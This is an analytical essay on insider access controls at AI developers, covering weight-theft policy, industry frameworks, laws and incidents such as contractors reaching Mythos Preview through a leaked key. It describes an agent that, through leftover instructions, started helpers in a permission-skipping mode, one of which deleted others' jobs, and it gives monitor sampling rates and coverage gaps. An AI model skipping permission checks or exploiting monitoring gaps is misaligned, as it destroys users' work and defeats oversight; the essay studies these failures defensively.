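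A 23-day copying time helps only if somebody notices the theft. At 10 megabytes per second, the theft would take 2.3 days, about the length of a weekend. Larger models take longer to copy, so the control becomes more effective as models grow, without adding work for staff. Anthropic says it aims to get the limit low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of its network.

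Limits on how fast data can leave a developer's systems make extra work for some staff. Anthropic wrote that setting the limits forced it to understand how data flowed out of its systems, which means that engineers had to trace the flows and find out which were legitimate. Anyone who regularly sends large datasets to a partner would also need another arrangement, since 200 gigabytes would take more than two days to send at 1 megabyte per second.

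The limit does not protect small secrets, since a page of notes on a training method would pass through in a few thousandths of a second. It also would not have stopped the researcher from borrowing the checkpoint if the copy only moved between folders inside the protected systems.

### The insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. The policy, as Anthropic quotes it, defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The standard still covers basic insiders, who have no such access and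 cannot request it.

The labels "sophisticated" and "basic" are misleading because they depend on a person's access, not her skill or intentions. A junior researcher who can request the weights counts as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker in the finance department counts as basic. Two-party authorization applies mainly to people whom the standard leaves out. Anthropic still applies controls to them but does not claim that these would stop them from stealing a model.

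Critics objected that Anthropic activated the standard only eight days after changing it. They also objected to the change itself, because the people with access to the weights are the insiders best placed to take them. The standard still covers spying by rival companies, and critics asked whether that includes a rival that uses the staff or machines of a cloud company that runs Anthropic's models. Defenders of Anthropic answered that very few people at its partners are authorized to reach the weights. The critics replied that the definition refers to access to systems that process weights, which could include many more people.

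In the policy's record of revisions, Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the danger behind ASL-3 becomes serious when large numbers of users can reach a model without safeguards. That danger is that people with basic scientific training could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of asking questions that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal a model, so it thought they did not significantly affect the risk. The company was also preparing for models that could do AI research. It said the main danger with those models was that the AI itself would sabotage work inside the company, which generally requires no theft of weights.

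The argument about numbers has a weakness because harm depends on how many people end up with the model, and one thief can supply everyone by publishing the files. Anthropic could withdraw access from users of a jailbreak or train its filters to block it, but it could not recall published weights. The argument is stronger if the thief sells to a single buyer, and stronger still if employees with access are so few and trustworthy that the chance of theft is tiny. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of that chance.

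Anthropic's reasons for excluding these insiders have also changed. In 2025 it said that ASL-3 models did not warrant protection against them. In February 2026 it kept them out of scope and said that defending against them would require security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The August 2026 risk report kept the exclusion and added that no leading AI developer has currently achieved that level of security, according to rud.is. Anthropic expects the task to get harder because it is adding computing sites whose security varies, and because closing off other ways of copying a model's abilities gives attackers more reason to steal weights.

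Workarounds make the distinction between the two kinds of insider less reliable. If a teammate gives a checkpoint to someone who has no access and cannot request any, the recipient is still a basic insider by definition, but now has the weights.

### What the latest policy recommends

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding about insiders, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

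The strictest requirements apply once AI can replace a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or once AI-driven research is expected to double the pace of progress. A developer should then be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use the models to do much more catastrophic damage. Anthropic thinks this would need an internal usage policy, strong compartmentalization and monitoring, with controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The company would also have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than its products. Anthropic puts the matching level of protection against outsiders at roughly RAND's SL4.

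These recommendations do not specify how much staff time the controls may take. The omission matters more at this threshold than at the earlier ones, because the rules here bind the chief executive and the most senior engineers, who have the most authority to demand exceptions.

### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published the following versions of their frameworks in 2025. Developers revise such documents often; for example, Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

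| Developer and document | What it commits to or describes | What it means for staff access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April) | Security controls for models with dangerous abilities | Access according to job, denied by default; approval by several people is one option |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September) | Recommended levels from RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability | Stricter limits at higher levels |
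| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February) | Protection against hacking and theft | A core research team for high-risk models; a small number of experts for critical ones |
| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* (February) | Protection of high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and against insiders | Weights mainly for core research, safety and security teams |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August) | Security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who is not backed by a state | Few specific demands |

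Microsoft explicitly names insiders as a threat. Google DeepMind includes them indirectly through RAND's security levels, since a developer at SL3 or above should be able to withstand them. Meta reduces the number of people who can access a dangerous model, which limits insider risk. OpenAI's measures restrict employees as well as intruders. xAI's commitment could cover a dishonest employee, but its wording is ambiguous.

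Microsoft promises protection against insiders without dividing them by access, while Anthropic's definition is precise enough for outsiders to see whom it excludes. This difference does not mean that Microsoft's staff face stricter controls than Anthropic's. A broad promise like Microsoft's attracts less criticism partly because it is harder to check.

None of the five frameworks estimates how much time its controls take from employees. Google DeepMind came closest when it introduced its first framework in May 2024. It acknowledged that stronger security could slow innovation and make AI less widely accessible, and said it wanted to balance these drawbacks against the risks. That first version also barred people outside the core research team from reaching a model's raw files on their own authority, with exceptions for business need. Such an exception can help a blocked researcher who knows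 about it and gets an answer in time, but the framework set no deadline for answering requests.

### Legal requirements in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those that make the most powerful ones. Companies can show that they are meeting these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

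The Code's safety and security chapter covers insiders more explicitly than most of the company frameworks. A company that signs must set a security goal stating which attackers it intends to withstand, and these must include insiders. The listed measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. Under the Code, companies should also authorise only the people who need access to the weights, enforce this with strong login checks and review the list regularly. Most of these requirements affect employees when they are hired, trained or given access. None of the listed measures addresses the time that controls take, but a company may replace one with another that achieves the same objective, so it could choose the less burdensome of two equally effective controls.

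A goal that covers insiders in general is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's standard, which excludes everyone who can request access to the weights, unless other controls protect against that group.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The framework must therefore cover insiders, but the law does not require any particular control, such as two-party authorization, or require companies to consider the burden on staff. It does bar retaliation against certain employees who report serious dangers. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a compliance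 document separate from its scaling policy, so a change to the policy does not automatically change its commitments under SB 53.

The law also requires these developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises in its framework that a second person will review every request for the weights, and managers know that colleagues approve requests without reading them, the company may be breaking a commitment that the state can enforce. It could reduce that risk by making the review easier to do properly, or by promising less in the framework.

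## Recorded cases at AI developers

To learn what staff and contractors at AI developers have done, outsiders depend on the few incidents that companies disclose or journalists uncover. Three of the best documented come from Anthropic, whose risk report of August 2026 covered events up to 15 July and described several of the company's own failures. The others come from news agencies and a report for the US government. Two criminal cases, over an alleged recording device at OpenAI and over trade secrets at Google, concern spying and theft rather than workarounds.

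### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were misusing one of its human feedback platforms. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in the platform. This gave them an API key, which let them send requests directly to the company's models. According to The Next Web, they then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

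The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. Anthropic did not know about the access during those two weeks and found out only because somebody outside the company spoke up. It cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. The contractors got no model weights or customer data, and their requests ran through the vendor's environment rather than the service that customers use, as rud.is notes.

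The contractors' copy of Mythos Preview ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk to be low. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the weapons risk was low but worries more about distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model.

None of these accounts explains why the contractors did it, and whether it fits the narrow definition of a workaround depends on their motive. A contractor who used a stronger model to finish rating tasks faster would have been taking a forbidden path to an assigned goal, which fits the definition, but one who wanted to try out a famous model or sell its answers would not. The Next Web's phrase about work outside their assignments suggests the second kind of motive, though it could just mean that the contractors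 used models nobody had assigned to them. On balance this looks like unauthorized access for private purposes, which only Alter's broader definition would include.

The key gave access to far more than the contractors needed for their rating task. Under the principle of least privilege, it would have worked only for the model they were rating.

### Whether this was the Discord group

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* described what sounds like the same event. It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous person who feared reprisal. The Next Web reported that the forum was a Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models, and that the group supported its account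 with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The two accounts compare as follows.

| | Anthropic's risk report, as commentators relate it | Press accounts of the Discord group |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors | A handful of forum members, one of them employed by a contractor |
| Means | A platform flaw that yielded an API key | The contractor's credentials, plus a guess at the model's location based on leaked information |
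| Where | A vendor's environment | A vendor's environment, according to Anthropic's statement |
| Duration | About two weeks for Mythos Preview | From the announcement earlier in April until at least 21 April |
| Other models | Yes | Yes, according to Bloomberg's source |
| How it came to light | An outside tip | A person who spoke to Bloomberg |

Bloomberg's article and Anthropic's account match on the month, the model, the kind of environment and the rough duration. The announcement came in the same month as the article, so the group had the model for less than three weeks, which is consistent with the two weeks Anthropic gave. The "outside tip" could also have been a journalist's request for comment.

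The accounts match less well on how the group gained access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the member with credentials works for a firm that evaluates Anthropic's models, and it mentions no flaw or key. This could be a loose description of the same method, since rating a model's answers is a kind of evaluation and a key is a kind of credential. The reports of when access ended also seem to conflict. Bloomberg's source said the group still had access, while Anthropic said it ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Both statements can be true if Bloomberg contacted the company shortly before publishing, or if two separate groups gained access through the same vendor.

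The Next Web covered both stories but does not connect them, and neither do rud.is or thezvi. The sources make it likely that the stories describe one event but do not establish it, so they cannot be counted with confidence as either one case or two.

The Discord group's motives are clearer than those of the contractors in the risk report. According to The Decoder, its members used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, and they reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. Tim Mackey of the software security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's publicity amounted to a challenge, like a hacking contest in which getting in is the prize. Neither the group's use of Mythos nor the hospital employees' search for a congresswoman's medical records was a workaround in the narrow sense.

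Some outsiders thought a leak of this kind was inevitable. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who said that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 3,000 people has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of letting someone else in. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 300 people it is 26%. A company can therefore choose its partners carefully and still lose control of who uses a model.

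Lindner then concluded that if a Discord group had got in, China had too. This does not follow, because the group included a contractor and had a strong interest in unreleased models, and its success is little evidence of what a foreign government had tried.

### Helper agents without permission checks

In the second case in the risk report, an employee gave an AI agent an ordinary, open-ended task on a large cluster of linked computers that held what Anthropic called very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents. Instructions left over from earlier use led the main agent to start them in a mode that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs that people had queued or running on the cluster.

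Anthropic found out through the deletion. The company did not log this employee's use of AI, and its automated monitoring, which reviews records after the fact, did not cover it. The helper agents were not reviewed for the same reason, and the missing log delayed the discovery. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no record to check this against.

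Nothing in the accounts suggests that the employee wanted to evade a control. Someone may have written the instruction to avoid interruptions, since an agent that asks for permission stops until a person answers. If ten helpers each ask six times an hour, their supervisor gets one question a minute all day, mostly about trivial actions. Two-party authorization causes similar friction, except that here the person approves and the software waits. A mode that skips the questions removes both the interruptions and the protection.

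Whether this was a workaround depends on which person one considers. Whoever wrote the old instruction may have deliberately bypassed the checks to get work done, which would be a workaround, or may have followed the rules of the day, perhaps on a less sensitive system. The employee who set the task probably made no decision about the checks. rud.is blames the failure to revisit the instructions.

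This case resembles that of a newcomer who learns a shortcut from colleagues, except that colleagues may mention that it is a shortcut. An instruction in a file takes effect for everyone who reuses the file, including people who have never read it, so the shortcut could persist even if the organisation fired or retrained everyone who had ever taken it.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the helpers from skipping the checks. When it published the risk report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of AI on the sensitive clusters. In its 31 August follow-up on alignment and security, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use by its frontier models and was building controls to keep employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. The word "accidentally" suggests the company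 regards such cases as mistakes, but software that refuses to start an unprotected agent would work equally well against deliberate shortcuts, because it applies regardless of intent.

### How much monitoring would notice

The risk report also gives unusually exact figures, which rud.is reproduces, for how much of Anthropic's internal AI traffic its monitors examine. These figures give some idea of how likely anyone is to notice a shortcut that does not break anything.

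| Internal traffic | Share that the monitor reviews |
|---|---|
| Long reasoning by models in common agent software | All |
| Other long reasoning that involves tools | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. They are researchers in AI control, a field concerned with models that misbehave, so they would notice a careless person mainly through an agent's odd behaviour.

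If an employee takes a shortcut through an agent 300 times in a year, and each use counts as one item for sampling, the monitor has a 45% chance (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰) of reviewing at least one use in the category sampled at 0.2%. In the category sampled at 25%, it is practically certain to review some. The monitor would still have to recognise the shortcut as a problem.

Anthropic acknowledges that the system does not cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to turn it off, which it sensibly describes only in the unredacted report. Employees who build and maintain these systems may know some of these methods anyway, which would meet Alter's fourth condition for a workaround, knowing how to do it. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

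In early April Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because its internal use of agents had outgrown its methods of controlling access. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

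This is one of the few public figures on how much staff time security work takes at an AI developer. If the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on it at 40 hours a week, that is 60,000 hours, or $12 million at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. For a model worth $1 billion, the work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of theft by 1.2 percentage points in total. The duration is a guess, and the engineers also worked on other things, so the actual cost could be lower, or higher if the researchers who joined in are counted. The work also differs from the burden of waiting for approvals, because the company chose to do it all at once and everyone could see it.

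### A safeguard off for eleven months

In the third Anthropic case, an internal-use flag switched off the classifiers against biological weapons on the human feedback platforms. This involved no workaround, though it appears worse than the other two cases. From May 2025 to April 2026, the roughly 50,000 people on those platforms had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

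The same flag also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers had nothing to notice. The Next Web does not report what led Anthropic to the flag. The gap ended in the same month as the tip about the contractors' key and involved the same platforms, so the investigation of one failure may well have exposed the other.

Anthropic then used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything people typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out harmful answers so that the company can fix them. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found nothing clearly concerning, although a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well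 as harmless uses.

The review is weakest at detecting an attacker who worked as a red-teamer. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would have looked like the other 378 red-teaming transcripts. If the random sample of 30 came from that group and five of the 378 had been malicious, the sample would have missed all five about two times in three. Anthropic's stronger argument is that building a weapon with a model's help would take repeated conversations over weeks, and most of these conversations were short.

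The company has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, because its February report had not considered the feedback platforms. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar faults existed. thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and that such mistakes tend to last a long time and apply at enormous scale.

A faulty setting can develop in the same way as a workaround, even though nobody chose this one. The flag existed because internal use could follow different rules from outside use, which is a normal authorized exception. The exception then reached 50,000 people it was never meant for. Similarly, an instruction written for the helper agents in one situation continued to apply in another. Punishing people would have prevented neither problem. Somebody had to check whether each old setting was still needed, which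 is dull work that employees rarely get credit for.

### Broad access and experiments on laptops

Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI employees had warned for years about how broad access was inside the company. The article also included OpenAI's reply. The warnings show that some employees were worried, but not how many people could open which files or whether anyone misused their access.

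Broad access makes workarounds unnecessary, since nobody needs to borrow a login to open a folder they can already open. A company with broad access would therefore count few violations, and might conclude that its staff were careful when its rules had not restricted them. If it then tightened those rules, it would count more violations even though the risk had fallen.

Broad access can result from workarounds, though. A manager tired of approving the same request every week can make the access permanent. The permission is then officially granted and recorded, but nobody has decided that the person needs it indefinitely. This is one way least privilege could erode without anyone breaking a rule, but no public evidence shows that it happened at OpenAI.

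A company whose employees keep raising the same problem has better information than the multinational in the shadow security study, where silence could be mistaken for a sign that all was well.

A 2024 report by Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI security, described unsupervised experiments on laptops, outside any controlled system. The US State Department had commissioned the report. The experiments were workarounds if a rule required staff to use controlled systems and staff avoided those systems because they were slow. If no such rule existed, the experiments were just poor practice. The motive was probably convenience, since a laptop is at hand and needs no request or queue.

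Gladstone was arguing for strict government controls on AI, which gave it a reason to include alarming examples, and outsiders cannot easily check accounts from inside companies. The practice also predates several of the present controls. It would be much harder at a company that enforces device authorization and keeps its weights in approved storage, as Anthropic says it does. But a researcher could still use a laptop to test a small model or a new training idea, because that requires no weights from the protected systems.

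### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Unlike the earlier cases, where the facts are incomplete but nobody disputes that something went wrong with a control, the OpenAI case involves a dispute over whether anyone broke a rule. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

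Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The control at issue was therefore an information policy rather than a technical barrier, and OpenAI has not publicly reported any harm from the researchers' conduct.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about how to do it, for example by sending a document through an unapproved channel. If Korbak knew of such a rule and broke it because the approved way was too slow or too narrow, that was a workaround. If the rule was vague or Korbak did not know of it, it was a misunderstanding. If the researchers were trying to get a warning past managers who wanted it kept quiet, their conduct was closer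 to whistleblowing. If no rule covered what they did, the company punished something else. Which reading is right depends on facts about the policy, and about what the three knew of it, that neither side has established publicly.

A secrecy rule can easily conflict with a duty to inform in the same job, as in this case. METR cannot assess a company without seeing material the company would not publish, so staff who work with METR must decide, sometimes several times a day, what they may share. Requiring approval for every decision slows the evaluation, but if no decision needs approval, the company depends on each person's judgement and may later disagree with it.

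The dismissals will also affect staff who had no part in them. A well-publicised firing makes people think they are more likely to be caught, which deters rule-breaking if they know exactly which act the company punished. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If colleagues cannot tell whether the offence was careless handling of information or an unwelcome opinion, the cautious ones will avoid both. They may also stop telling managers about rules that do not work, which would deprive managers of one of the few ways to learn about workarounds before an incident.

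### What a handful of cases cannot show

These cases do not show how often people work around access controls. Calculating a rate would require a count of the occasions on which someone could have done so, and no developer has published how many access requests its staff make, how many they abandon or how often colleagues help out informally. A few contractors among 50,000 is a tiny share, but it includes only those whom somebody reported.

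The recorded cases are likely an undercount, because the two larger ones came to light through luck or damage before any monitor designed to catch them raised an alarm. An outsider exposed the contractors' key, and the deleted jobs led to the discovery of the helper agents. Monitors may have caught many smaller problems, since the risk report has an appendix of minor incidents.

Anthropic also chose which failures to disclose. It calls them a "representative sample", as thezvi points out, and it redacted at least one incident entirely. Anthropic had asked its model Mythos 5 to review the draft report, and published the model's criticism that this incident was among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and that the company could have described it in abstract terms. That incident concerned the behaviour of models, so it may have no bearing on staff. A report on catastrophic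 risk would in any case have little reason to mention an engineer who approves requests without reading them.

Comparing companies is harder still. Half of the cases here come from Anthropic because it publishes this kind of report, partly, it says, to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many occur, how many it notices and how many it is willing to describe. A company that had 20 incidents a year, noticed 10 and described three would look less safe than one that had 200, noticed 20 and described none.

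## How tolerated workarounds help malicious insiders

Workarounds by honest staff can help thieves, so they are relevant even to criminal cases such as those at Google and OpenAI. A thief can use a shortcut that a colleague created for convenience. And where staff break a rule every day, someone who breaks it to steal looks much like everyone else.

### Openings that colleagues leave

The researcher's borrowed checkpoint is now in her team's folder, outside the restricted project. Suppose 12 people could open the original and 40 others can open the folder. If one person in 1,000 would steal a model given the chance, the probability that at least one person with access would steal this one rises from about 1.2% to 5%. A dishonest colleague could also message the researcher's old teammate with the same story about a deadline, and the teammate could not tell the two requests apart. If he later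 became suspicious, he could not report the request without admitting his own violation.

Attackers have used such openings in past cases. In a 2005 study, Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme and the US Secret Service examined 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged their employer's computer systems. Most of the attackers had used a colleague's account, a shared account or a hidden account they had created themselves. Many had already left the company. A shared account is useful to a former employee because the company cancels his own login when he leaves but may not change a password that a whole team knows.

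The CERT cases cannot show how much password sharing raises the risk, because they include only people who were caught. CERT also had no comparison group of companies where staff shared passwords and nothing happened.

The political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan reached a similar view by studying security failures at nuclear sites, military bases and other guarded places. One of the ten lessons in their *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) is not to assume that staff follow security rules. They argue that managers want work done on time and that people are rarely promoted for time spent on security procedures. Bunn and Sagan chose cases where security had failed, so the guide explains how protection breaks down but does not measure how often.

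### The colleague who helped Edward Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large number of secret documents about the agency's surveillance. People still disagree about whether he was a whistleblower or a criminal. His case is relevant to access control because he reached material that his own permissions did not cover.

According to a memo the NSA sent to Congress in February 2014, a civilian employee told the FBI that he had let Snowden use his digital credentials to reach classified information, although he knew the agency had denied Snowden that access. At Snowden's request, he also typed his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured it without his knowledge. The agency found that the employee had not known what Snowden planned. He lost his security clearance and resigned.

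Snowden disputes part of this. Reuters reported in November 2013 that he had persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to hand over their logins, and in January 2014 he denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. The memo, written after his denial, describes only one colleague helping him with credentials. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that he had obtained colleagues' credentials by misleading them, but it had not interviewed Snowden or potential prosecution witnesses, and no court has tested either version. It is also unclear how many documents he reached with colleagues' credentials, since as a systems administrator he could already open a great deal.

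If the memo is right, the employee did what most respondents to the Israeli hospital survey said a colleague had done for them. He probably saw it as a favour, as would most hospital staff who do the same. He could not tell from the favour itself what Snowden intended.

### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company.

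According to the 2024 indictment, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to an office building in December 2023, while Ding was in China. The scans made it look as though he was at work in the United States at a time when Google had begun to ask him questions. The badge played no part in copying the files, which Ding had mostly finished months earlier. The indictment does not establish what the colleague thought the favour was for, and covering for a friend who is away from the office is fairly common.

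According to the indictment, when a Google investigator asked Ding about files he had uploaded, he said he wanted them as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted them. Employees who save copies of their work for a future job application could truthfully give the same explanation. Less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. In CERT's cases, people who steal intellectual property also often take some of it in their last month.

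A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge overturned part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of the espionage charges but upholding the theft conviction (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge found that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case should worry security teams, because a disorganised thief was still able to copy files for almost a year.

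### One malicious event in 1,300

The second link is that frequent harmless violations make thefts easier to miss, because thefts become a smaller share of the violations flagged. Suppose a developer's monitoring flags every breach of its data-handling rules. Staff break the rules harmlessly 300 times a week, and once a month somebody breaks them to steal. That makes about 1,300 harmless violations a month (300 × 4.33 weeks), so about one flagged event in 1,300 is malicious. If the company cuts harmless violations by 90%, to 30 a week, about one in 130 is malicious.

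| | 300 harmless violations a week | 30 harmless violations a week |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless events flagged each month | 1,300 | 130 |
| Share of flagged events that are malicious | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 130 |
| Hours needed to check them all, at 15 minutes each | 325 | 33 |
| Chance of reaching the malicious one, if staff can check 100 a month | 8% | 76% |

The thief behaves the same way in both columns. In the first column, checking every event would take two investigators all month. They would find 1,300 innocent explanations for every theft, and might well stop listening carefully to the explanations.

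Better filtering software is of limited help when harmless violations are common. A filter might flag 90% of malicious events and 5% of harmless ones. If a company has one malicious event and 1,300 harmless violations a month, the filter raises 65 false alarms, and about one alarm in 73 is real. With 130 harmless violations, it raises six or seven false alarms, and about one alarm in eight is real. To get the same result with 1,300 harmless violations, the filter would have to flag only 0.5% of them.

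The example assumes that the harmless violations actually stop. If the company deletes the rule instead, the alerts about them disappear, but so does any alert about the thief. The example also assumes that the thief has to break a rule. An engineer who steals only files he is allowed to open, through a channel he is allowed to use, would not be flagged.

Violations are also unlikely to be spread evenly across staff. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, firms that monitor employees' handling of data consistently report that a small group usually accounts for many of the violations. If a tenth of the staff commit 80% of the 1,300 violations, the other nine tenths commit only 260. A thief in the larger, more careful group would then be easier to find, because the theft would be one of about 260 violations, compared with about 1,040 among the habitual rule-breakers.

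### What breach data show

The Verizon report, the broadest recent collection of insider data, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in the year ending October 2025. A breach here is an incident in which data reached someone unauthorized. Insiders were involved in 12% of them, down from 18% the year before. Many of the insider cases were mistakes or what Verizon calls "unapproved workarounds" that backfired.

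Verizon puts deliberate misuse of access in a separate category, with 766 confirmed breaches, or about 3.5% of the total. Its breakdown of motives can add up to more than 100%, because a case can have several:

| Motive for misuse | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Convenience | 60% |
| Money | 33% |
| Espionage | 4% |
| Grudge | 4% |
| Fun | 2% |

Verizon gives the example of an employee who, for convenience, emails company data to a personal account to work from home. This is a workaround in the narrow sense, but Verizon counts it as a breach because the data went somewhere the company had not authorized. The share of such cases rose this year, though Verizon has not yet called it a trend.

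In Verizon's figures, convenience is a more common motive than money, but by less than two to one. In the survey by Posey and Shoss, non-malicious violations outnumbered retaliatory ones by 28 to one. Both findings can be right, because Posey and Shoss asked about every lapse, while Verizon's data includes a case only if someone noticed it, confirmed that data had got out and recorded it. Thieves set out to take data, so their violations are much more likely to meet those conditions, and companies have more reason to investigate them.

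Misuse had peaked at nearly 8% of breaches two years earlier. Verizon attributes some of the fall to changes in which organisations supply its data and how well they can detect malicious insiders, so the figures are weak evidence that insiders have become more honest. Its breakdown of misuse by job is even less reliable because it covers only 89 cases. Ordinary users were responsible for 54% of these. Developers and system administrators were responsible for some of the others, which worries Verizon because they have more access.

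Verizon explains that insiders are hard to catch in the act because they often use access their employer gave them. It recommends reviewing the activity of people with sensitive access when they resign or lose their jobs, a simple check that has uncovered numerous breaches in Verizon's dataset. The check would be suited to catching a thief like Ding, who downloaded the files shortly before leaving, but it comes too late if he has already passed them on.

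Unapproved AI tools add to the number of harmless events. Using them is now the third most common non-malicious insider action that data-loss software detects, after a fourfold rise in a year. Source code is by far the most common type of data that staff send to these tools. At an AI developer, some of that code could be valuable to a competitor.

The Ponemon Institute's 2025 survey estimated that insider incidents cost organisations an average of $17.4 million a year, and attributed 55% of incidents to negligence and 25% to malice. The survey covered organisations that had already had a serious insider incident, so the average does not describe a typical company. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the survey. DTEX is also one of Verizon's research partners, so the two reports are not fully independent.

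### The supervisors of Jack Teixeira

Warnings other than alerts also get lost. Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and in 2024 he pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

Colleagues had noticed his behavior well before that. A court filing by prosecutors described internal memos from three occasions. In September 2022 someone saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket, and his superiors told him to stop taking notes. In October they had reason to think he was ignoring an order to stop looking deeply into intelligence material. In January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing intelligence that had nothing to do with his job.

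The Air Force inspector general investigated the unit and published the findings in December 2023. Some of the leaker's supervisors knew of up to four incidents that they had a duty to report. A few of them knew more and deliberately withheld details because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The investigators found no evidence that the supervisors knew he was giving documents to outsiders.

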